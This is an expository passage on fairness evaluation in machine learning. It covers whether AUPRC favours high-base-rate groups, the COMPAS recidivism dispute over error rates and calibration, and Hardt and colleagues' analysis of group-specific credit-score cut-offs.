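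The first part of the theorem, on AUROC, is correct, and much of the second part also holds. The gain from fixing a mistake is the precision at the positive divided by r − 1 and by the number of positives. If precision is the same at both mistakes, or lower at the lower one, fixing the upper mistake always gains more. A model that ranks cases reasonably well usually has its highest precision near the top, so the theorem's conclusion will usually hold. Fixing the lower mistake can gain more only if precision rises steeply further down the list and at least four negatives rank above the positive in the upper mistake. This can happen by chance when positives are very rare.

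### What happens as a base rate approaches zero

Theorem 3 concerns two groups, for one of which the model's scores are perfectly calibrated. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the probability that the mistake whose correction would most improve AUPRC involves only members of the other group approaches 1.

Calibration limits how many members of a low-rate group can have high scores, because the average score in a calibrated group equals the base rate. If the base rate is 1%, at most 2% of the group can score above 50%, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%. If the base rate is 5%, the limit is 10%. Most of the low-rate group therefore ranks low, where putting people in the right order raises AUPRC less. McDermott and colleagues call the assumption of perfect calibration restrictive and suggest later work relax it.

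A bigger weakness of the theorem, which the paper does not discuss, is that the number of cases is fixed, so as the base rate approaches zero, the group will almost certainly have no positives at all. Its negatives all have scores close to zero and rank below everyone in the other group. Any mistake left to fix must then be in the other group, whether the metric is AUPRC, AUROC or any other. The conclusion of Theorem 3 therefore holds despite the error in Theorem 2, but it cannot show that AUPRC is less fair than AUROC. That difference appears when the low-rate group still has some positives to misrank, as in the list of ten, and the best evidence for such cases is experimental.

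### Simulated groups

McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size with base rates of 5% and 1%. They started from scores with an AUROC of about 0.85 and improved them step by step, once with AUROC as the goal and once with AUPRC. They repeated this on 20 random data sets with each of two procedures.

The first procedure fixed one mistake at a time for 50 steps, with 200 cases in each group. To optimise AUROC, it picked mistakes at random, since fixing any of them raises AUROC by the same amount. To optimise AUPRC, it always picked the mistake with the highest score. The high-rate group improved far more than the other under AUPRC, while the two improved about equally under AUROC. But always choosing the highest-scored mistake assumes that Theorem 2 holds, so the result shows what follows from the theorem and does not test it.

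The second procedure is a better test because it calculated the metrics themselves. At each of 25 steps, it generated random reshufflings of the list (15 according to the main text, 20 according to the appendix), in which no case moved more than three places, and kept the one that scored best on the metric being optimised. A reshuffling could make the ranking worse in some places and better in others, as changes to real models do. When the procedure optimised AUPRC, the high-rate group improved but the low-rate group's AUROC fell below its starting value. When it optimised AUROC, both groups improved.

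Each group in this experiment had 100 cases, of which five were positive in the high-rate group and one was positive in the low-rate group. In each run, the low-rate group's AUROC depended entirely on where that one case ranked. Repeating the experiment on 20 data sets reduces the effect of chance, but the groups were still much smaller than in most real test sets, and one base rate was five times the other.

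### Real data sets

McDermott and colleagues then trained models on four data sets using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. In each data set, they compared groups by sex and by race, which gave eight comparisons. To rule out effects of group size, they discarded members of the larger group until the two groups were the same size.

| Outcome (data set) | Groups | Higher base rate | Lower base rate | Ratio |
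|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Sex | 30.1% | 10.7% | 2.81 |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Race | 24.6% | 12.2% | 2.02 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC) | Race | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.49 |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | Sex | 52.0% | 39.4% | 1.32 |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | Race | 55.4% | 42.3% | 1.31 |
| Passing the bar exam (LSAC) | Race | 96.5% | 77.2% | 1.25 |
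| Death in intensive care (MIMIC) | Sex | 12.5% | 11.9% | 1.05 |
| Passing the bar exam (LSAC) | Sex | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.01 |

For each comparison they trained many models, weighting the two groups differently in training so that some models favoured one group and some the other. They measured how closely the models' overall AUPRC and overall AUROC each tracked the gap between groups, defined as AUROC in the high-rate group minus AUROC in the low-rate group. If AUPRC favours the high-rate group, models with a higher AUPRC should tend to have a larger gap in that group's favour, and this tendency should be stronger than for AUROC.

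The results were mixed where the two base rates were close. Where they were further apart, AUPRC tracked the gap more closely than AUROC did, as predicted. Across the eight comparisons, this difference between the metrics tended to be larger when the base rates were further apart (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002). Neural networks gave similar results.

The correlation is strong, but it comes from only eight points, which are not independent because each data set supplies two. Both comparisons with a ratio of 2 or more come from the income data. In the COMPAS and LSAC data, positives were not rare. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios were much lower than in their simulations, and suggest that this may explain why the effect was mild. They also measured a tendency across many models, so we cannot tell how much larger the gap would be in the one model a developer would choose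 by AUPRC. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AUPRC favours high-rate groups, but gives little idea of how much a real group would lose.

### Comparing groups by their own AUPRC

AUPRC depends on the base rate even when a model works equally well for everyone. This creates a separate difficulty for developers who try to catch the problem by calculating AUPRC for each group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of bias in chest X-ray models, for example, uses overall AUPRC to measure performance and the difference in AUPRC between groups to measure fairness.

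Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. If 30% of cases in one group are positive and 5% in the other, the model's precision is 77% in the first group and 30% in the second. In simulations with random scores, *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that AUPRC also rose with the share of positives, while AUROC averaged around 0.5.

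A gap in AUPRC may therefore reflect only a difference in how common the outcome is. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) found that the mix of positive and negative images in each group could change the size of a gap in average precision, and even which group appeared worse off. They advise evaluators either to compare true and false positive rates or to give every group the same proportion of positives. *SubROC* (2025) presents a method that searches a data set for the subgroups a model serves worst. It reports that AUROC finds these subgroups more consistently than AUPRC because AUROC is less affected by the balance of positives and negatives.

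Another option is to correct for the base rate. Sutariya and Petersen's (2025) *meval*, a set of software tools for comparing groups, includes the area under the precision-recall-gain curve, which rescales precision and recall relative to each group's base rate. Groups with few positives most need this correction, but Sutariya and Petersen found that the area can be impossible to calculate when a group is small and its positives are rare. They therefore also provide a version that covers only part of the curve.

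### How the advice spread

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, mostly from a preprint server, for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when one outcome is much rarer than the other. They filtered the papers by keyword, used two language models to narrow the selection, and reviewed the rest themselves. They found 424 papers that made or repeated the claim.

Of these papers, 167 gave no citation for the claim. Of the 257 that did, 135 cited only papers that do not make it. One earlier paper, cited for the claim 144 times, argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative when positives are rare, but does not say that developers should prefer the area under it. The curve shows how a model would perform at each threshold, while the area combines all the thresholds into one number, including ones nobody would use.

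McDermott and colleagues also answer the common complaint that AUROC is too optimistic when positives are rare. They point out that AUPRC is usually lower, but that choosing between two models depends on which one scores higher. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to medical metrics, agrees that AUROC does not overestimate performance and explains that AUROC and AUPRC differ because they measure different things.

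Some of these papers concern serious medical decisions or tasks where fairness is important, so the practice has reached areas where it could do harm. There is no evidence here that it has harmed anyone.

### When AUPRC is the better choice

AUPRC suits tasks where only the top of the list matters and false positives are expensive. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for drug development. A laboratory can afford to test only the most promising candidates, and it doesn't need to be fair to the rest. AUPRC gives more weight to improvements near the top of the list, whereas AUROC weights all improvements equally, including those among molecules the laboratory will never test.

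They recommend AUROC when developers do not know how people will use a model, and when missing a positive is much worse than raising a false alarm. In early cancer screening, for example, doctors would probably set a low threshold. The model would flag all the patients with the highest scores, so fixing mistakes among those scores would not change who was missed.

Their advice is less convincing when a hospital has limited places on a treatment programme and wants to share them fairly between groups. They recommend AUROC here too, because AUPRC may favour the group with the higher rate of positive cases. But they also say the ideal metric would reward a model for correctly ordering the highest-risk people within each group, and AUROC gives no extra weight to those people.

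A group-balanced average, the mean of the average precision calculated within each group, may suit this purpose better. In the earlier list of ten, the model that improved only the high-rate group scores 0.50, and the one that ordered the low-rate group perfectly scores 0.79. This reverses the ranking of the two models because the low-rate group's positive is no longer ranked against people from the other group. However, a group with only one positive then determines half the score.

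Beam (2025), in *Resolving Power*, compared how well AUROC and AUPRC distinguish better models from worse ones. AUROC was generally better, but AUPRC did better when the models were already good and the outcome was rare. A developer working in those conditions may therefore have a sound statistical reason to use AUPRC, even though it may also favour a group with a higher rate of positive cases.

### Why AUROC alone is not enough

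AUROC can omit the information doctors most need, such as how many patients a model misses at a given threshold. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura (2026) used records of 17,018 patients with COVID-19 from 41 Brazilian hospitals to predict which patients would need dialysis. About 9.5% of them needed it. The model had an AUROC of 0.928, but at a threshold of 50% it found only 37.2% of the patients who needed dialysis, and 46% of its alarms were false. In a hospital without dialysis, staff who relied on those alarms might transfer many patients too late.

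The problem may have been the threshold rather than the model's ranking. With the threshold at 10%, the model identified 83.7% of the patients who needed dialysis, although precision fell from 53.9% to 40.0%. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it stayed at about 0.93, and AUPRC would not have changed either. The study plotted precision-recall curves but did not use the area under them to choose models. Its results therefore support reporting errors at an actual decision threshold, but not replacing AUROC with AUPRC.

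Ventura also argues that AUROC barely responds when a model gets worse. Ventura tried several ways of rebalancing the training data, including one that discards many of the patients without the outcome. In a model that predicted deaths, this method cut the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, from 0.721 to 0.345. AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.809, which Ventura calls a modest reduction. The fall looks small because of AUROC's scale, but it means that the share of pairs in the wrong order more than tripled, from 5.5% to 19.1%.

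A high AUROC also does not guarantee a high AUPRC. Mihelich, Castagnos and Dognin (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, derive a formula for the highest and lowest AUPRC possible at a given AUROC, and show that the range can be wide even when AUROC is high. For this reason, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both. AUROC measures how well a model orders patients overall, while average precision shows whether its most confident predictions are mostly right. McDermott and colleagues criticise choosing models by AUPRC merely because positives are rare, but they do not object to reporting both metrics.

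Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of their theorems, and some later work has accepted their practical conclusion. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, cites them for the view that neither area is always preferable. It adds that neither shows how many false alarms doctors would face. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for tasks where the proportion of false detections must stay below a fixed limit, and instead measures how many positives a model can find within that limit.

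An institution that knows its limit or threshold doesn't need the area under a curve, which averages over all possible limits or thresholds. For example, a hospital that can treat 50 patients could count how many of the 50 highest-ranked people in its test data are ill, and how many ill people in each group are not among those 50.

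## Recidivism scores with equal accuracy and unequal errors

A disaggregated evaluation that reports only accuracy can miss a large difference in the kinds of error a system makes about each group. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In one Florida county, its accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants. But among defendants with no new arrest over the next two years, it had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

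People have argued since 2016 about whether this makes COMPAS unfair. Part of the argument is mathematical, because a tool can rarely satisfy every criterion of fairness at once. The rest is about what risk is and whether arrests measure it.

### ProPublica's test

Northpointe, which later became Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software, which does not use race as an input, gives them scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

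*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation ProPublica tested these scores in Broward County, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them by name and date of birth to later court records. It defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. It combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" category, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that both attract more interest from supervision agencies.

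The counts below are ProPublica's, and the percentages follow from them.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
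| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Accuracy differs by about 3 points, but the true and false positive rates each differ by about 20. (ProPublica's summary gives 59% and 63% as the shares of white and Black defendants for whom the tool predicted recidivism correctly. Those figures are precision, not accuracy.)

Black defendants made up just over half of the 7,214 people in this part of the analysis, so a larger group outweighing them does not explain the problem. COMPAS correctly identified a larger share of Black than white defendants who would be arrested again, but a smaller share of those who would not. These differences nearly cancel out in the accuracy figures. False alarms made up 60% of its errors for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants.

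Errors in ProPublica's data make the exact figures less certain. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and court records and found that 3.75% were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reports an important error in how ProPublica put together its two-year data.

### The developer's defence

*Response to ProPublica*, by Equivant (formerly Northpointe), "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a higher-risk rating had a similar meaning for Black and white defendants. About 63% of Black defendants and about 59% of white defendants with that rating had a new arrest. AUROC was also similar for the two groups, which the company called "accuracy equity". Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated by race. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against judging fairness by false positive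 rates, gives the example of a score of 8, at which Black and white defendants are equally likely to have a new arrest.

Judges have good reason to want this property. If a score of 8 meant a 70% risk for one group and a 50% risk for another, judges would have an incentive to read the same score differently depending on a defendant's race. COMPAS did have this problem between women and men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

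Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates and setting the cut-off too low. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that the gap was wider at the cut-off Northpointe preferred, which counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. ProPublica had also compared people with the same criminal history, age, sex and later arrest record, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

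ProPublica also wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own counts, 63% of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with higher scores. ProPublica based its conclusion on the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. This ratio measures how much a higher score should raise an estimate of someone's risk. The estimate starts from a higher base rate for Black defendants, so it can end up higher after a smaller increase.

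### Why the criteria conflict

Both sides had described COMPAS more or less correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same precision for both cannot also have the same true and false positive rates for both unless it produces no false positives.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and PPV its precision.

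1. The true positives, as a share of the whole group, are p × TPR.
2. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, because precision is the share of flags that are correct.
3. The false positives, as a share of the whole group, are therefore p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group without the outcome, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

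Suppose a tool has 60% precision and a 60% true positive rate in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate of reoffending is 50%. The tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders, and since 60% of its flags are correct, it also flags 200 of the 500 other people, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 other people, a false positive rate of 17%.

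The identity rules out equal error rates, but the gap in false positive rates did not have to be as large as it was in Broward County. Part of that gap arose because COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants. If it had flagged only 52.3% of Black defendants who had a new arrest, the same share as for white defendants, and kept its precision of 63%, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 33% instead of 45%.

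Chouldechova describes the trade-offs a developer could make. One option is to keep precision equal at 59% and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate. COMPAS would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%. Another is to equalise both error rates and let precision differ. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, its precision would have been 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A white defendant with a higher-risk rating would then have been less likely to be rearrested than a Black defendant with the same rating. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases, and notes that developers can achieve it by setting a separate threshold for each group.

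Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that needs no threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all three conditions only if everyone's outcome can be predicted perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make this possible but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the shared base rate as their score would work, but that score could not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the software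 with a human assessor would not avoid the conflict.

### Ranking people from different groups

Northpointe based its claim of accuracy equity on AUROC calculated separately for Black and white defendants, which compares defendants only with others of the same race. Courts apply the same scale to everyone, so it also matters how the score ranks defendants of different races against each other.

Suppose a tool gives risk scores to four people in each of two groups:

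| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 |

Within each group, every reoffender scores above every non-reoffender, so AUROC is a perfect 1. But both reoffenders in B score below both non-reoffenders in A. Any threshold low enough to flag a reoffender in B therefore also flags everyone in A.

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposes a measure for this, cross-group AUROC or xAUC. It is the chance that a random positive from one group scores above a random negative from the other. In the example, xAUC is 1 for positives in A against negatives in B, and 0 for positives in B against negatives in A. Overall AUROC is a weighted average of these two values and the two within-group AUROCs, and is 0.75 in the example.

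Kallus and Zhou trained a new model on ProPublica's data instead of using COMPAS's own scores. They measured how often it ranked a defendant with no new arrest as safer than a defendant with one:

| No new arrest | New arrest | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 73.7% |
| White | White | 70.1% |
| Black | White | 60.4% |
| White | Black | 81.3% |

Within-group AUROC suggests that the model works slightly better for Black defendants. But in pairs of a Black defendant who had no new arrest and a white defendant who did, the model ranked the Black defendant as riskier about 40% of the time. When the races were reversed, it ranked the white defendant as riskier in about 19% of pairs. A second method, trained directly to rank well, had almost the same gap.

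Kallus and Zhou also tried rescaling Black defendants' scores without changing their order. This raised the 60.4% figure to 72.4% and lowered the 81.3% figure to 71.6%, while overall AUROC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. Much of the gap therefore closed because the ranking became worse for white defendants. They present this to illustrate how much one would have to distort the scores, and they doubt that adjusting them is appropriate.

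### Equal treatment of equal risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the criteria conflict, but they think it is a mistake to equalise error rates. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, this policy will usually produce different error rates.

To see why, suppose everyone has either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending, the court knows each person's risk exactly, and it detains anyone whose risk is above 50%.

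| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| People at 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court treats people with the same risk the same way, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in A as in B. This pattern resembles the one in Broward County. Cross-group AUROC has the same limitation. Reoffenders in A score above non-reoffenders in B in 82% of pairs (counting ties as half), while reoffenders in B score above non-reoffenders in A in only 55%. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating such a gap as unfair involves a moral assumption when base rates differ.

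Discrimination in such a system would consist of applying different standards to people near the threshold, but error rates also depend on people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of police who start arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences. If these people have a low risk of violence, courts will release them, which will add true negatives and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants, even though the police are treating Black people worse.

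One can also equalise the rates by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward data, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They then blurred the Black defendants' scores by replacing high and low ones with averages. The false positive rates became equal only when AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. The alternative is to use separate thresholds. With a shared threshold of 25% as the starting point, they calculate that equal false positive rates would require detaining white defendants at a risk of 17% and Black defendants only at 31%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument makes sense only in this order.)

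This objection is a convincing argument against the idea that unequal error rates prove discrimination. But it does not show that COMPAS treated people with equal risks equally. That depends on how well its scores measure each person's risk, which calibration cannot establish. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Northpointe's evidence would not rule out a similar flaw in COMPAS.

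### Arrests and offences

The data record new arrests, so the argument about equal risks also depends on arrests being an accurate measure of reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people with no new arrest had probably committed another crime.

This would matter less if the police caught offenders of every race at the same rate. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they expect less bias. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021)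 found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race.

One might expect the gap in error rates to disappear if the true base rates were equal. Fogliato and colleagues tested this idea on ProPublica's data. They assumed that the arrest records were right about Black defendants, but that another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, which makes the two base rates about equal. The results depend on how COMPAS had rated these hidden reoffenders:

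| | White, if all were rated low risk | White, if all were rated higher risk | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 29% | 5% | 45% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 60% | 37% | 28% |

Both gaps remain under any assumption about the ratings, and in most cases they are larger than in the arrest data. Northpointe's defence would also be weaker, because any hidden reoffenders rated higher-risk would raise precision for white defendants, possibly well above the 63% for Black defendants. Nobody knows whether the true rates are equal, and Fogliato and colleagues chose their assumptions partly for simplicity. But their result undermines the common view that the unequal errors are merely a by-product of unequal base rates.

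*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) responds to critics who say that fairness constraints put the public at risk by making predictions less accurate. It argues that this loss of accuracy is measured against arrests, and that a constraint may correct a bias in the arrest data instead of adding an error. That is possible, but bias in the arrest data affects every figure calculated from them, including the error rates that such constraints equalise. Fogliato and colleagues point out that a model may look fair when judged by arrests but be unfair when judged by offences.

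### What equal accuracy certifies

If a tool is equally accurate for two groups, a randomly chosen member of either group is equally likely to get a wrong prediction. This rules out a system that works for one group and fails for the other. But a wrong prediction can rate a defendant's risk either too high or too low, and the two errors have different consequences.

Chouldechova works out these consequences for a simple sentencing rule in which a higher-risk rating brings a longer penalty. Suppose a court held everyone with a higher-risk rating for 30 days and released everyone else at once. At ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who were not arrested again would spend an average of 13 days in jail and white defendants 7. For those who were arrested again, the averages would be 22 and 16 days. Black defendants would spend longer in jail whether or not they were arrested again, although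 the tool's accuracy differs by 3 points between the two groups. Real judges can depart from the score, and ProPublica's error tables do not show how often they did.

If a higher-risk rating instead brought help, such as drug treatment or job training, the more serious error would be a rating that was too low. COMPAS gave a low-risk rating to 48% of the white defendants who were later rearrested and 28% of the Black defendants who were, so white defendants would more often miss help they needed.

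## Credit scores and separate cut-offs for each group

Errors in lending do the most harm to people who would repay a loan but cannot get one. Lenders judge their policies by total profit, an aggregate metric that adds up gains and losses over all borrowers. A policy can maximise profit while refusing far more creditworthy people in one group than in another.

Hardt and colleagues used US credit scores to estimate how much profit a lender would lose by satisfying different fairness criteria. They found that a separate cut-off for each racial group could give creditworthy people in every group an equal chance of a loan while keeping 92.8% of the maximum profit. US law forbids lenders to set different cut-offs by race, and some researchers also think the practice is unfair.

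### The data and the break-even point

The study used 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, which the credit agency TransUnion had supplied for a Federal Reserve report. The scores run from 300 to 850 and are closely related to FICO scores. The data cover four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. According to *Classification*, 174,047 people had both a score and a known outcome; 77% of them were white and 10% were Black.

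Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account during the next 18 to 24 months. US lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates, and about 82% of people with that score did not default. The study treats 82% as the lender's break-even point, which assumes that a default costs about 4.6 times as much as a repaid loan earns. If each repaid loan earns $18 and each default costs $82, 100 loans to people with an 82% chance of repaying earn nothing overall.

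Borrowers are much more likely to default on at least one of their accounts than on a particular new loan. At a score of 620, the probability of default on a new loan is only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account because more defaults make the differences between criteria easier to see. Their profit figures are therefore useful for comparing policies, but are not predictions of a real lender's losses.

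On a scale from 0 to 100, the Federal Reserve found average credit scores of 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. A cut-off that excluded the lower-scoring half of the population would have admitted 55% of white people, 31% of Hispanic people and 15% of Black people. To admit 55% of Black people, a lender would have had to lower the cut-off into the second-lowest tenth of scores.

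### Five lending policies

Hardt and colleagues compared the most profitable version of each of five policies. "Creditworthy" here means that a person would not default.

| Policy | How the lender sets cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, at the score where 82% of its members repay | 100% |
| One cut-off for all | At the score where 82% of people overall repay, about 620 | 99.3% |
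| Equal opportunity | To approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | To approve the same share of creditworthy people and the same share of defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | To approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Under the first two policies, creditworthy Black people were much less likely to qualify than creditworthy people in the other groups. *Classification* repeats the analysis assuming that a default costs six times as much as a repaid loan earns. Under that assumption, the maximum-profit policy approves creditworthy Asian people at twice the rate of creditworthy Black people.

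Equal opportunity closes this gap by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants and raising it for the group whose creditworthy members previously had the highest approval rate. Each group's new cut-off lies between its cut-offs for maximum profit and demographic parity. Demographic parity reverses the gap, so that creditworthy Black people qualify more easily than other creditworthy people. It also approves many more people who will default. In the *Classification* version, it approves more than three times as large a share of Black defaulters as of Asian defaulters.

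Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Using one cut-off for everyone costs only 0.7%, because people with the same score have similar repayment rates whatever their race. A lender that cares only about profit therefore gains little from knowing an applicant's race. But a single cut-off barely helps the creditworthy Black people whom the maximum-profit policy refuses.

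### How to find each cut-off

A lender can find the cut-offs for equal opportunity from each group's receiver operating characteristic curve, counting people who repay as the positives:

1. For each group, start with a cut-off so high that nobody qualifies and lower it gradually. At each score, plot the share of creditworthy people approved on the vertical axis and the share of defaulters approved on the horizontal axis.
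2. Choose a height on the vertical axis, such as 70%, and draw a horizontal line. The point where it meets a group's curve gives the cut-off that approves 70% of that group's creditworthy people.
3. Add up the profit from all groups at those cut-offs.
4. Repeat with other heights and keep the most profitable one. The search is quick because profit rises to a single peak and then falls.

To meet demographic parity, the lender approves the same share of each group. To maximize profit, it can set each group's cut-off at the score where an applicant has an 82% chance of repaying.

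Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must match on both axes, so they must be at the same point. If their curves do not cross, ordinary cut-offs can achieve this only by approving everyone or nobody. To avoid that, the lender has to make results worse for the group whose scores are more accurate, which it can do by deciding some applications at random.

Suppose a cut-off in group B approves 70% of creditworthy people and 30% of defaulters. In group A, where the score is more accurate, a high cut-off approves 60% of creditworthy people and 10% of defaulters, and a low one approves 100% and 90%. The lender could approve everyone in A above the high cut-off, a random quarter of those between the two, and nobody below the low one. It would then approve 60% + ¼ × 40% = 70% of creditworthy people in A and 10% + ¼ × 80% = 30% of defaulters, the same as in B.

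Randomising in this way is a form of levelling down, because it stops the lender from using its better information about group A but helps no one in group B. In the credit data, equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so creditworthy people in every group were slightly less likely to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

### How profit penalises uncertainty

A group can lose out under a profit-maximising policy simply because the lender's score predicts repayment poorly for its members. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 80 would repay. In A, the score separates 50 people with a 96% chance of repaying from 50 with a 64% chance. In B, the score is useless, so the lender can only estimate an 80% chance for everyone. If the lender needs at least an 82% chance of repayment to break even, it approves the safer half of A and nobody in B. It therefore lends to 48 of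 the 80 people in A who would repay and to none of the 80 in B.

With the earlier gain of $18 per repaid loan and loss of $82 per default, this policy earns $700. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender could also approve 60 people in B at random, of whom 48 would repay and 12 would default. The lender would lose $120 on those loans, reducing total profit to $580.

If the lender then developed a score for B as informative as the one for A, it could earn $1,400 while satisfying equal opportunity. The improvement would be worth $820 to a lender that had to satisfy it, but only $700 to one that did not. Hardt and colleagues make this argument for equal opportunity, which moves the burden of uncertainty from applicants, who cannot improve the score, to the lender, who can.

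Equalized odds creates a stronger incentive but costs the lender much more. Because the score for B is useless, any policy approves creditworthy people and defaulters in B at the same rate. The lender would have to do the same in A, where only 80% of its loans would then be repaid and it would lose money. Its best option would be to lend to nobody. This would be true even if B were a tenth of the size, whereas equal opportunity costs the lender less when B is smaller.

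In the credit data, the scores were less accurate for every minority group than for white people. Lower accuracy cannot fully explain why creditworthy Black people did so badly, because the scores were also less accurate for Asian people, who did much better. Black people's low average score must also matter, as the different mix of risks did in the earlier court example.

The study shows that a policy can score better on an aggregate metric while producing a larger gap between groups. The two most profitable policies were the ones that made it much harder for creditworthy Black people to qualify. But Hardt and colleagues applied hypothetical policies to old records, so they did not show that any lender had refused these people in order to increase its profit.

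### The case against separate cut-offs

Corbett-Davies and Goel's principle that equal risks deserve equal treatment applies to loans as well as bail. Under equal opportunity, a lender might refuse a white applicant with an 83% chance of repaying and approve a Black applicant with a 75% chance. Under one economic definition, decision makers discriminate when they sacrifice profit to avoid dealing with certain people, regardless of motive. A lender that refuses white applicants whose chance of repaying is above its break-even point could fit that definition.

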